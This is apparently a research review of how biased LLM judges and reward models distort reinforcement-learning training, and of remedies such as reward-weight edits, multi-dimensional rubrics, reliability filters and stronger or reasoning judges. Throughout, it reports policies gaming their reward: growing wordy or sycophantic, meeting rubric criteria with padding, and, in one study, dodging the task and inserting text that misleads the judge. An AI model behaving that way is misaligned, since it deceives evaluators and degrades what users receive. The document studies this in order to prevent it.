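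Their method works on conventional reward models, which turn a response into a long list of numbers, h, and calculate the score as a weighted sum of them. BiasReducer changes only the weights, w. It starts from seven named attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing without good reason). For each attribute, it takes these steps:

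1. Train a small network to detect the attribute in h, using measurements such as word counts and, for most attributes, rewritten responses that have more or less of it.
2. Find the direction C in which h tends to move when the attribute increases.
3. Reduce the weights along that direction: new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

If length affected only one number in the list, a λ of 1 would set that number's weight to zero and a λ of 0.5 would halve it. The method picks the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. For each new set of responses, it then corrects up to four attributes, chosen by how strongly the scores depend on them.

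One test shows how strong the biases were before editing. It contains 1,000 pairs in which people preferred one response although the other was at least 30 per cent longer and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with people on an average of 32.8 per cent of these pairs, and the worst, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, agreed on 20.3 per cent. After editing, the average rose to 50.8 per cent and the Mistral model's score to 56.1 per cent.

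Liu, Miao and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO, one on the Mistral model's scores from before the edit and one on its scores from after. Claude Sonnet 5 evaluated both policies on 100 new prompts.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily wordy | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | |
| Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Original reward model | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
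| Edited reward model | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | | |
| Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Original reward model | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Edited reward model | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

With the original reward model, Qwen became much wordier and hardly any better. With the edited one, its quality improved more and its wordiness rose only slightly. Llama's quality improved equally with either reward model, but the edited one left it less wordy than before training. The edit reduced wordiness by 16 and 15 percentage points, somewhat more than chance would easily produce with 100 prompts. The differences in sycophancy come from only four and eight responses. Qwen's quality gain is also small and might not recur in repeated training runs.

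The method doesn't transfer directly to a prompted judge, which writes its rating as text and has no single set of score weights to edit. A developer who uses such a judge through a company's API can't change its weights at all. The edits also stay fixed during training and cover only the seven named attributes, so a bias toward the word "empower" would remain.

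## Does scoring several dimensions make training tolerant of a biased judge?

A developer can split a single score into several instead of correcting it. The judge rates different dimensions of a response, such as accuracy, completeness and tone, and a formula adds up the ratings to give the reward. A dimension can be one rubric criterion or a group of related ones. In theory, random errors in different dimensions partly cancel, and a bias in one dimension has only a small effect on the total.

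### How far noise averages out

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for the first effect. If the errors on different criteria are independent, average zero and have the same variance,

noise variance of the reward = noise variance of one criterion / effective number of criteria

effective number of criteria = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

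With M equally weighted criteria, the effective number is M. The seven criteria in the sodium bicarbonate example have weights that add up to 5.3 and squared weights that add up to 4.37, so their effective number is 5.3²/4.37, or 6.4. A rubric with one criterion weighted at 5 and five weighted at 1 has an effective number of 3.3.

Suppose a judge gets each pass/fail verdict wrong 10 per cent of the time, at random. Each verdict then has a noise variance of 0.09. Averaging eight equally weighted verdicts lowers the variance to 0.011. The standard deviation is then 0.11, or about one point on a scale from 1 to 10. An overall rating with a standard deviation below one point is therefore at least as steady as the average of eight such verdicts.

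The judge's errors on different criteria are probably not independent. *Rubric Dropout* (Bhattarai et al., 2026) and *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) both collect every verdict on a response in a single judge call. If the judge misreads the response, the mistake can affect several verdicts at once. Eight criteria whose errors have an average correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, by the formula for correlated scores. Scoring each criterion in a separate call should reduce this problem, but costs more.

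Rubric totals can still be quite steady. In *RAR²*, Yin and colleagues had three judges grade 100 responses to finance and law tasks four times each. The standard deviation of a response's total across the four gradings, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 1.5 points with GPT-6 Astra, 3.1 with Claude Opus 5 and 5.4 with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. The same judges didn't also give overall ratings, so it isn't clear how much of this steadiness comes from the rubric.

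Averaging scores across criteria can make the total steadier without making it more informative, because it can also shrink the real differences between responses. Those differences survive if responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, but they partly cancel if each response is strong on a different criterion. With M unrelated criteria, the signal variance and the noise variance both fall by a factor of M, so the signal-to-noise ratio is no better than for a single criterion.

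### When dilution works and when it fails

Suppose a judge rates responses from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, the five scores are averaged, and four of eight responses end with a warm closing unrelated to their quality. If the judge adds 0.2 to those responses' tone scores, their averages rise by 0.04. If the closing leads the judge to add 0.2 to all five scores, the averages rise by 0.2, as a single overall rating would with the same bias.

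The effect on training depends on how much scores on the other dimensions vary. In the table, all eight responses deserve the same tone score. Their deserved scores on the other four dimensions have a standard deviation of either 0.2 or 0.02 and are unrelated to each other and to the closing.

| Biased dimensions | Standard deviation of the other four | Bonus in the total | Bias's share of reward variance | Advantage gained from the closing |
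|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | 0.2 | 0.04 | 6% | 0.49 |
| All five | 0.2 | 0.20 | 61% | 1.56 |
| Tone only | 0.02 | 0.04 | 86% | 1.86 |
| All five | 0.02 | 0.20 | 99% | 1.99 |

Scoring several dimensions dilutes the judge's bias in the first row but not in the third. In the third row, the other dimensions barely vary, and a bias in tone alone has more influence than a bias in all five dimensions has in the second row.

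Dimensions can stop varying early in training. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a model on four rewards and found that the one for correct formatting levelled off after about 50 steps. Once every response in a group satisfies a dimension, that dimension no longer affects the advantages, and the remaining ones gain influence. A prompt's rubric may also cover few dimensions to begin with. Xia and colleagues sorted the criteria in a set of chat rubrics into five dimensions and found that each prompt's rubric covered two to five of them.

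Many real biases probably affect several dimensions. A longer response has more chances to satisfy every criterion, and a response that claims to meet all the requirements may sway the judge on each one. In a similar case, a policy that Xia and colleagues trained on rubric scores learned to satisfy more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant material.

### Rubrics against a single rating

The best-known evidence for rubric rewards is the comparison by Gunjal and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In relative terms, their best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench than a policy trained on a single rating from 1 to 10, and up to 7 per cent higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so that gain could partly reflect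 features that only this judge scores highly. GPQA Diamond doesn't have this problem because it is multiple-choice.

In a second experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
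| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric gained 12 points over the plain rating. Giving the judge a reference answer instead of a rubric gained 7.8 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains.

Noise averaging can't explain the rest, because all five policies in the table learned from one overall rating per response. In the rubric conditions, the judge read the criteria and weighed them itself. Gunjal and colleagues also tried adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights, which did somewhat worse overall. Scoring several dimensions was not enough by itself, since adding up verdicts on a fixed list of general qualities, such as conciseness and correctness, did worse still. Gunjal and colleagues attribute that result to the list missing what each prompt required.

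Gunjal and colleagues also varied the size of the judge. Policies trained with rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, and those trained on plain ratings scored between 0.220 and 0.254. The rubric raised the score most, by 0.047, when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They conclude that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed only from 0.034 to 0.029. The gain with the small judge is better evidence that a rubric can partly make up for a weak judge, though it doesn't show what happens when a judge has a strong preference that the policy can exploit.

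Gupta and Joshi cite another result in favour of splitting up the reward. A judge using a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, but policies trained with it were better.

### The total rises while conciseness falls

Even if every verdict were correct, a weighted sum would let the policy neglect one dimension to gain more on others. Xia and colleagues tracked this while training Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on rubrics for chat, science and medicine, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They sorted the chat criteria into instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety.

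The total chat reward kept rising, but the score for communication style stagnated. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight for communication style, fell steadily. The dimensions that improved had much larger total weights than those that stagnated or declined. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard rose at first and then declined.

To fix this, they calculate a separate advantage for each dimension, average these with equal weights, and normalise the result within the group again. They compared this method with Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of the rubric when calculating rewards so that the policy can't rely on any particular criterion. The table shows average test scores over steps 400 to 600, when the damage from over-optimisation usually appears.

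| Reward | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric Dropout, 30% | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Rubric Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Equal dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Treating the dimensions equally beat the weighted sum on all four tests, although the policies' total rubric rewards were almost the same throughout training. The largest gain, 9 points on GPQA Diamond, is the least certain because that test has only 198 questions. The gain was smallest in medicine, where the original weights were already the most balanced. Conciseness scores also held up better late in training.

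The experiment shows that balancing the dimensions can limit one kind of reward hacking. It doesn't isolate the effect of a biased judge, because a policy can become less concise to score higher on other criteria even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

### Does normalising each dimension amplify noise?

The remedy builds on *GDPO*, which normalises each reward separately before adding them:

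1. For each reward, calculate advantages within the group, as GRPO does.
2. Add the results, multiplying each by a weight if some rewards matter more.
3. Apply the batch normalisation that ODRPO also uses.

Suppose there are two pass/fail rewards and two responses, and the first response fails both. GRPO gives the second response the same advantage whether it passes one or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Under *GDPO*, the second response's advantage before the third step is twice as large if it passes both rather than one.

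In the paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to call software tools. Over five runs, its average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and its output was correctly formatted 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation had helped with a single noisy reward, but here it left the model producing no correctly formatted output. Programs checked all the rewards, so the experiments did not test judge noise.

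*GDPO* normalises each dimension separately, which gives every dimension that varies the same influence, whether the variation is signal, noise or bias. This can increase or reduce the effect of noise. Suppose the responses' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, all of it signal, and their tone scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, all of it noise. Tone accounts for 3 per cent of the variance if the scores are simply added, but half if they are normalised separately first. If the noise in tone had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead, normalising would reduce tone's share from 80 per cent to half.

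*Decomposer* (2026) describes how one high-variance reward can dominate a simple sum. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that summing can also amplify noise. When two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, as completeness and brevity do, their sum varies little, so GRPO divides by a small standard deviation. *GDPO* avoids both problems but creates a similar one within each dimension, because it divides each dimension's reward by its own standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates noisier as the reward's variance shrinks. The small constant in the divisor helps only when the standard deviation is almost exactly zero.

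In the example of the warm closing, separate normalisation gives a bias in tone 20 per cent of the variance in both groups, up from 6 per cent in the varied group and down from 86 per cent in the similar one. This makes dilution much more dependable, but if the other dimensions tie completely, tone still accounts for all the variance. When the bias affects all five dimensions, normalising them separately doesn't help. The bias's share rises from 61 to 71 per cent in the varied group and stays at 99 per cent in the similar one.

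The third and last step also affects how much a judge's mistake counts. Suppose four of five dimensions tie within a group and the fifth varies only because of one mistaken verdict. Before that step, the group's advantages have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 2.24 in a group where all five dimensions vary independently. *GDPO* scales the whole batch together, so the group with the mistake keeps its smaller influence. Xia and colleagues scale each group separately, which gives that group as much influence as any other. Giving the dimensions equal weight still improved their results, so in their experiments the better balance probably outweighed the harm from the extra noise.

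### A lower weight may not help

Dilution depends on the policy learning less from a dimension when its weight is lower. An experiment in *GDPO* casts doubt on this. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, earned one reward for a correct maths answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share changed clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

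According to the paper, the policy maximises the length reward whatever its weight because staying short is much easier than being right. Under GRPO, the weight also cancels out in any group where all the answers are right or all are wrong, because only length varies within that group. A policy can exploit a judge's bias toward a stock phrase at least as easily as it can exploit a length limit.

When the policy earned the easier reward, for length, only if its answer was correct, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent under GDPO and from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent under GRPO. More answers went over the length limit, as intended.

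*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. A response that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, so good scores on minor criteria can't make up for the failure. The method improved average results on 15 image-and-text tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points over rewarding correct answers alone. It also changed how the criteria were scored, so the improvement may not come from the zero-reward rule alone.

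With such a gate, a bias on a minor criterion can raise the reward only when the response passes the essential ones. But the judge's errors on the essential criteria no longer average out. If a rubric has five essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one independently 5 per cent of the time, 23 per cent of fully correct responses get a reward of zero. The policy also gains more from a bias toward passing an essential criterion, because the rest of the reward depends on passing it.

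### Removing or down-weighting unreliable criteria

*RAR²* filters out criteria whose repeated verdicts are too unstable, which removes many of the dimensions that *GDPO* would amplify. On HealthBench, more than 40 per cent of the criteria were unstable during training. The gains of about three points described earlier depended on which criteria were dropped. When the same number were dropped at random, the 4-billion-parameter policy did worse on all five test sets than when it was trained without a filter.

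The gains also depended on the filter's threshold, which is the minimum probability of being reliable that a criterion needs to be kept. At the chosen threshold of 0.55, HealthBench performance was 49.7 per cent, compared with 46.2 without a filter. At 0.40, the filter removed less than 2 per cent of criteria and performance was 46.7. At 0.70, it removed 26 per cent and performance fell to 44.6.

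The filter helped most when the judge reasoned least, as expected if the filter works by removing noise. Human experts who did not know which policy had written which response also preferred the policy trained with the filter, choosing its response in 72 of 100 medical pairs and the unfiltered policy's in 9. In finance and law, they chose the filtered policy's response in 79 pairs and the unfiltered policy's in 18.

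Another of the paper's results is harder to accept. Yin and colleagues report that, for one judge, mistaken passes and fails fell from 27.8 per cent of the verdicts checked by experts to 1.8 per cent. The filter dropped only 15 per cent of the verdicts, too few to account for a fall of 26 percentage points. The experts labelled the verdicts for the two methods separately, with "drop" as an extra option for the filter, which may have affected the comparison.

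In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the weight of unreliable dimensions instead of removing them. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Ratings on rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences. The correlation between entropy and agreement was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another, though each figure comes from only ten rules.

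*ENCORE* makes each rule's weight proportional to e^(−entropy/2). A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets about twice the weight of one with an entropy of 2. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the ten ratings and combined its predictions using these weights. The reward model chose the better response in 88.5 per cent of RewardBench's safety pairs, up from 85.5 per cent with equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five safety tests. They didn't train a policy.

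Entropy is a poor substitute for repeated verdicts. It measures how much a rule's ratings vary across a dataset, including variation that reflects real differences in quality. A judge that gives every response the top score has zero entropy and receives the highest weight, even though its scores don't distinguish between responses. Like the filter in *RAR²*, the method also misses consistent bias, which can produce low entropy.

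*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) uses a method from educational testing that could, in principle, detect some biases. The method treats the criteria as test questions and the response's overall quality, z, as the ability being tested. A response passes a criterion with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where a is the criterion's discrimination, b is its difficulty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of z that best explains the response's verdicts, given a prior that favours average quality.

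If the judge is biased on one criterion, its verdicts on that criterion will fit poorly with the others, and the model can reduce the criterion's influence by giving it a low discrimination. But if the same feature sways the judge on every criterion, the verdicts will agree with each other and the model will treat the feature as a sign of quality, which could reinforce the bias.

The protection may be weak even in the first case. Letting discrimination vary raised the model's score for predicting missing verdicts only from 79.4 to 79.5, where guessing scores 50. The trained policy satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with ordinary GRPO, in a comparison with one training run per method. Yazdani and colleagues also corrupted the verdicts on a fixed 30 per cent of criteria, but they only compared the resulting advantages with the originals and did not train a policy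 on them.

### What happens when a policy trains on a biased rubric?

No published experiment appears to have compared a policy trained with bias in one dimension of the judge's score to a policy trained with bias in all of them. The idea that scoring several dimensions makes training tolerant of a biased judge is therefore inferred from the arithmetic and has not been demonstrated.

In the closest test, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a planted feature to the total rubric score. Because the overall scale of the reward doesn't affect GRPO, this is equivalent to adding one worthless criterion to a clean rubric. With a bonus of 0.3, that criterion has 0.3/1.3, or 23 per cent, of the total weight, compared with 19 per cent for a single essential criterion in the bicarbonate rubric.

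When the worthless criterion carried 23 per cent of the rubric's weight, the "feel free" closing still spread to 60 per cent of the policy's medical answers. This took only 68 steps longer than with a bonus of 1.0, which gives the criterion half the weight. Wang and colleagues didn't test the much smaller shares that a single criterion has in a long rubric.

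## Does strong supervision make training tolerant of a biased judge?

"Strong supervision" can mean a more accurate judge, a rubric that draws on experts or reference answers, supervised fine-tuning on example answers before reinforcement learning, or a trusted reward that sometimes replaces the judge's. Any of these might produce a better policy, but they make training more tolerant of bias only if the same bias in the judge does less damage than it would without them. Most of the experiments measure how good the policy became and don't test whether the supervision reduced the damage from bias.

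### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI varied only the judge's accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the judge marked each criterion as pass or fail.

They chose the judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with the majority verdict of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table gives percentages of all criteria.

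| Judge | Agreed: medical | Agreed: science | Wrongly passed: medical | Wrongly passed: science | Wrongly failed: medical | Wrongly failed: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

They took GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge and GPT-4o-mini as the weak one. (Qwen3-30B, the size of model that Patel and colleagues used as their judge, did much worse than either and erred almost entirely by passing too much.)

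Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test questions, and both the training judge and the panel graded the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | New medical credits that were wrong | New science credits that were wrong | HealthBench: best | HealthBench: final |
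|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 0.293 | 0.277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% | 19–28% | 0.319 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's reward levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rewards rose together, and the share of wrong credits showed no upward trend.

The share could have risen without the weak judge's mistakes becoming more common. The policy writes a new answer at each check, so some criteria that failed 25 steps earlier pass by chance alone. Once real improvement stops, mistakes make up more of the new credits. The panel's flat reward and the decline on HealthBench are better evidence that the policy was no longer improving. Even so, the policy trained with the weak judge kept three-quarters of its best gain on HealthBench and finished well above its starting score of about 0.23.

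Random errors would probably have done less harm. If the starting model's answers meet 30 per cent of the criteria, close to the share that Mahmoud and colleagues report, then GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate on medical criteria is about 0.15 and its false-negative rate about 0.23, so 1 − a − b is about 0.63. Random errors at these rates should slow learning without stopping it. The early plateau suggests that the policy was learning to produce the kinds of answers that the judge passed by mistake.

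Those mistakes fell into three groups. In 36 per cent of 53,447 cases, the judge passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. If a criterion in the antibiotic example required the answer to say that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics only kill bacteria, a judge might pass an answer that mentions only viruses. In another 35 per cent of cases, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a related but different point.

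The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions, so a policy could in principle exploit it in the same ways. Using a larger policy didn't fix the problem either. With the weak judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters ended with better medical answers than the 7-billion-parameter one, but their share of wrong credits also rose by about 25 points.

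The panel is made of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers. On a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 for medicine and 74.5 for science. By this measure, the strong judge was as good as the panel, so some of its 15 to 21 per cent of "wrong" credits may have been right. The weak judge scored only four to six points lower but led to a much worse training run, although each setting was run only once.

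### Judges that reason before they score

Reasoning in writing before scoring can also make a judge more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the policy. They used gpt-oss-120b, the strong judge in the Scale AI study, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others were trained first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then to score with reinforcement learning.

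The researchers used each judge to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps. For some of the judges, the table shows how closely they agreed with gpt-oss-120b beforehand (100 is perfect agreement) and how gpt-oss-120b scored the resulting policies.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
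| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

Every judge without reasoning led to reward hacking. Larger judges only delayed it and allowed a higher peak score first. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request prevented it. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training predicted the quality of the resulting policies poorly. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but gpt-oss-120b scored its policies much lower by the end of training.

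The high scores in the table are misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a reasoning judge and found that it consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the judge into giving high scores. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this didn't solve the problem. The same responses also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred them to those of a much stronger model in about 90 per cent of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

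Imitation may explain why gpt-oss-120b missed the problem. A judge that copies another model's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so text that misleads the judge also misleads that model. The reasoning judges that hadn't imitated gpt-oss-120b had different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the policies that exploited them. Making a training judge more like the evaluator can therefore hide reward hacking instead of preventing it.

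This result also limits what we can conclude about strong judges from the Scale AI experiment. The reasoning-trained policies improved slowly at first, and their scores jumped only after 700 to 1,000 steps, while Mahmoud and colleagues trained for fewer than 500. Their judge gave separate verdicts on criteria instead of one overall score, which may make it harder to mislead, but their run was too short to rule out a similar late jump.

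### How capable does a judge have to be?

The judge's accuracy matters up to a point. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. GPT-4o-mini was 82.9 per cent accurate on medical criteria, just above the lower figure, and the policy trained on its scores improved for a while and then declined.

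Reaching that accuracy doesn't always require an expensive judge. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had eight models check 624 claims in a long report against their cited sources, judging whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. People had reviewed all the reference labels.

The researchers measured accuracy with F1, which is high only if a judge accepts most of the good citations and few of the bad ones. GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance, with 0.908. Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about 23 times as much per decision, scored 0.866, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.700. On factual support, Opus scored highest (0.750) and GPT-OSS-120B lowest (0.649), but all the confidence intervals overlapped. GPT-5-mini and Opus had helped produce the labels, which may have favoured them slightly.

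Leung and colleagues didn't train a policy. Their more useful finding for training is that judges with similar F1 scores often made their mistakes in different directions. An invented example shows why that matters. In their data, about 18 per cent of citations really supported the claim, or 184 in 1,000. Suppose two judges check 1,000 such citations:

| Judge | Good citations accepted | Bad citations accepted | F1 | 1 − a − b |
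|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 160 of 184 | 90 of 816 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Strict | 112 of 184 | 8 of 816 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

If the errors are random, the lenient judge is better because it gives a stronger average push toward good citations. But 36 per cent of the citations it accepts are bad. If those 90 bad citations share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, such as a well-known source on roughly the right topic, the strict judge is much safer. Neither F1 nor the error rates alone show which case applies.

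Developers can also repair a specific weakness in a judge instead of switching to a better one. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short pieces of text that made a judge pass wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. A new search still found text that fooled the repaired judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time, so the repair mainly fixed the weaknesses found in the first search.

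### Three judges, similar policies

*QUBRIC* seems to contradict the Scale AI result. In that experiment, the researchers trained the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B model separately with three judges, using the same prompts and rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the resulting policies on two parts of Arena-Hard and on PLawBench, a test of legal reasoning in Chinese.

| Training judge | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
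|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policies differed by at most 1.9 points on any test, compared with the 4.3-point spread across five judges in the RaRE experiments. Using Sonnet as both a judge and the evaluator doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison, because the policy trained on its scores scored lowest on both parts of Arena-Hard.

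The judges may have been too similar to produce different policies. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, Qwen3-235B was right 83 times and Sonnet 4.6 was right 81 times. Qwen3-235B was too lenient, wrongly passing 16 criteria and wrongly failing one, while Sonnet was too strict, wrongly passing one and wrongly failing 18. But uniform leniency or strictness cancels out in GRPO. *QUBRIC* gives no such figures for Qwen3-32B, so it's unclear whether the smaller judge was less accurate.

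QUBRIC's runs were also short, so a difference between its judges might have appeared later. They lasted 60 steps, probably about one pass through the 8,000 training prompts, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through more than 12,000. In the Scale AI study, the policy trained with the weak judge kept improving on HealthBench until step 200. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the earliest of the planted biases took hold at step 68.

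A third explanation, for which there is some direct evidence, is the training data. *QUBRIC* rewrites vague requests into specific scenarios and writes criteria that contain the facts needed to check them. A judge doesn't have to know why water expands when it freezes if the criterion says that the response must mention hydrogen bonding. Four judges agreed with a reference judge more closely on criteria that contained the facts (an average of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) than on criteria that relied on the judge's own knowledge (0.61), although there were only 59 criteria in the second group. *QUBRIC* also keeps only prompts on which the starting model passes between 20 and 50 per cent of the criteria.

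Prior fine-tuning wasn't enough to protect a run that used the same starting model and judge on the original, unrewritten requests. The reward rose on the training prompts but fell on new ones, and the gap between them widened to about 0.3, compared with 0.07 for the rewritten requests. Responses grew 56 per cent longer, and the policy did worse than the fine-tuned model on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts (68.6 against 71.0, with an earlier evaluator).

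The evidence therefore favors QUBRIC's prompts and rubrics over its fine-tuned starting model as the explanation. To confirm this, the researchers would have to repeat the judge comparison on the original requests and see whether the policies diverge.

### What the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge can't make up for what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy they had trained with the strong judge. They asked the panel to compare the policy's answers with the starting model's, once with the rubrics and once without.

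With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without them, it preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent. The panel's ratings from 1 to 7 show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that required answers to include a fact, a warning or a piece of formatting, and under 9 per cent was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of penalty criteria that it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. This pattern is consistent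 with the rubrics having caused the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the rubrics to test this.

The 78.4 per cent figure may exaggerate the problem. In the rubric-free comparison, the panel had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, and conciseness was one of the five qualities it rated. A panel with more neutral instructions might have preferred the starting model less often. Still, all three panel members reported a decline. The overall rating fell less with the strong judge (0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science) than with the weak judge (2.26 and 1.65).

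An experiment with a shopping assistant in *QUBRIC* shows that adding criteria to a rubric can fix known omissions. When the rubrics covered only what each customer had asked for, the assistant became more helpful. But compared with a policy trained only on automatic checks, duplicate recommendations rose from 2.8 to 13.2 per cent and invented product codes from 11.3 to 29.5 per cent. Adding five general criteria aimed at such faults cut duplicates to 1.6 per cent and invented codes to 7.7 per cent, while average helpfulness dropped by less than a point.

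General warnings about possible mistakes seem to help less. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with their usual rubrics and another with the "pitfall" criteria removed, and both scored 37.2 per cent on HealthBench. They suggest that a language model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make. The shopping criteria had the advantage of targeting faults the researchers had already identified.

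### Rubrics from experts and reference answers

A reference answer helps the model that writes the rubric decide what a good response must contain. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison on HealthBench, using reference answers raised the score from 32.0 to 35.9 per cent, and the resulting rubrics did about as well as those written by human experts.

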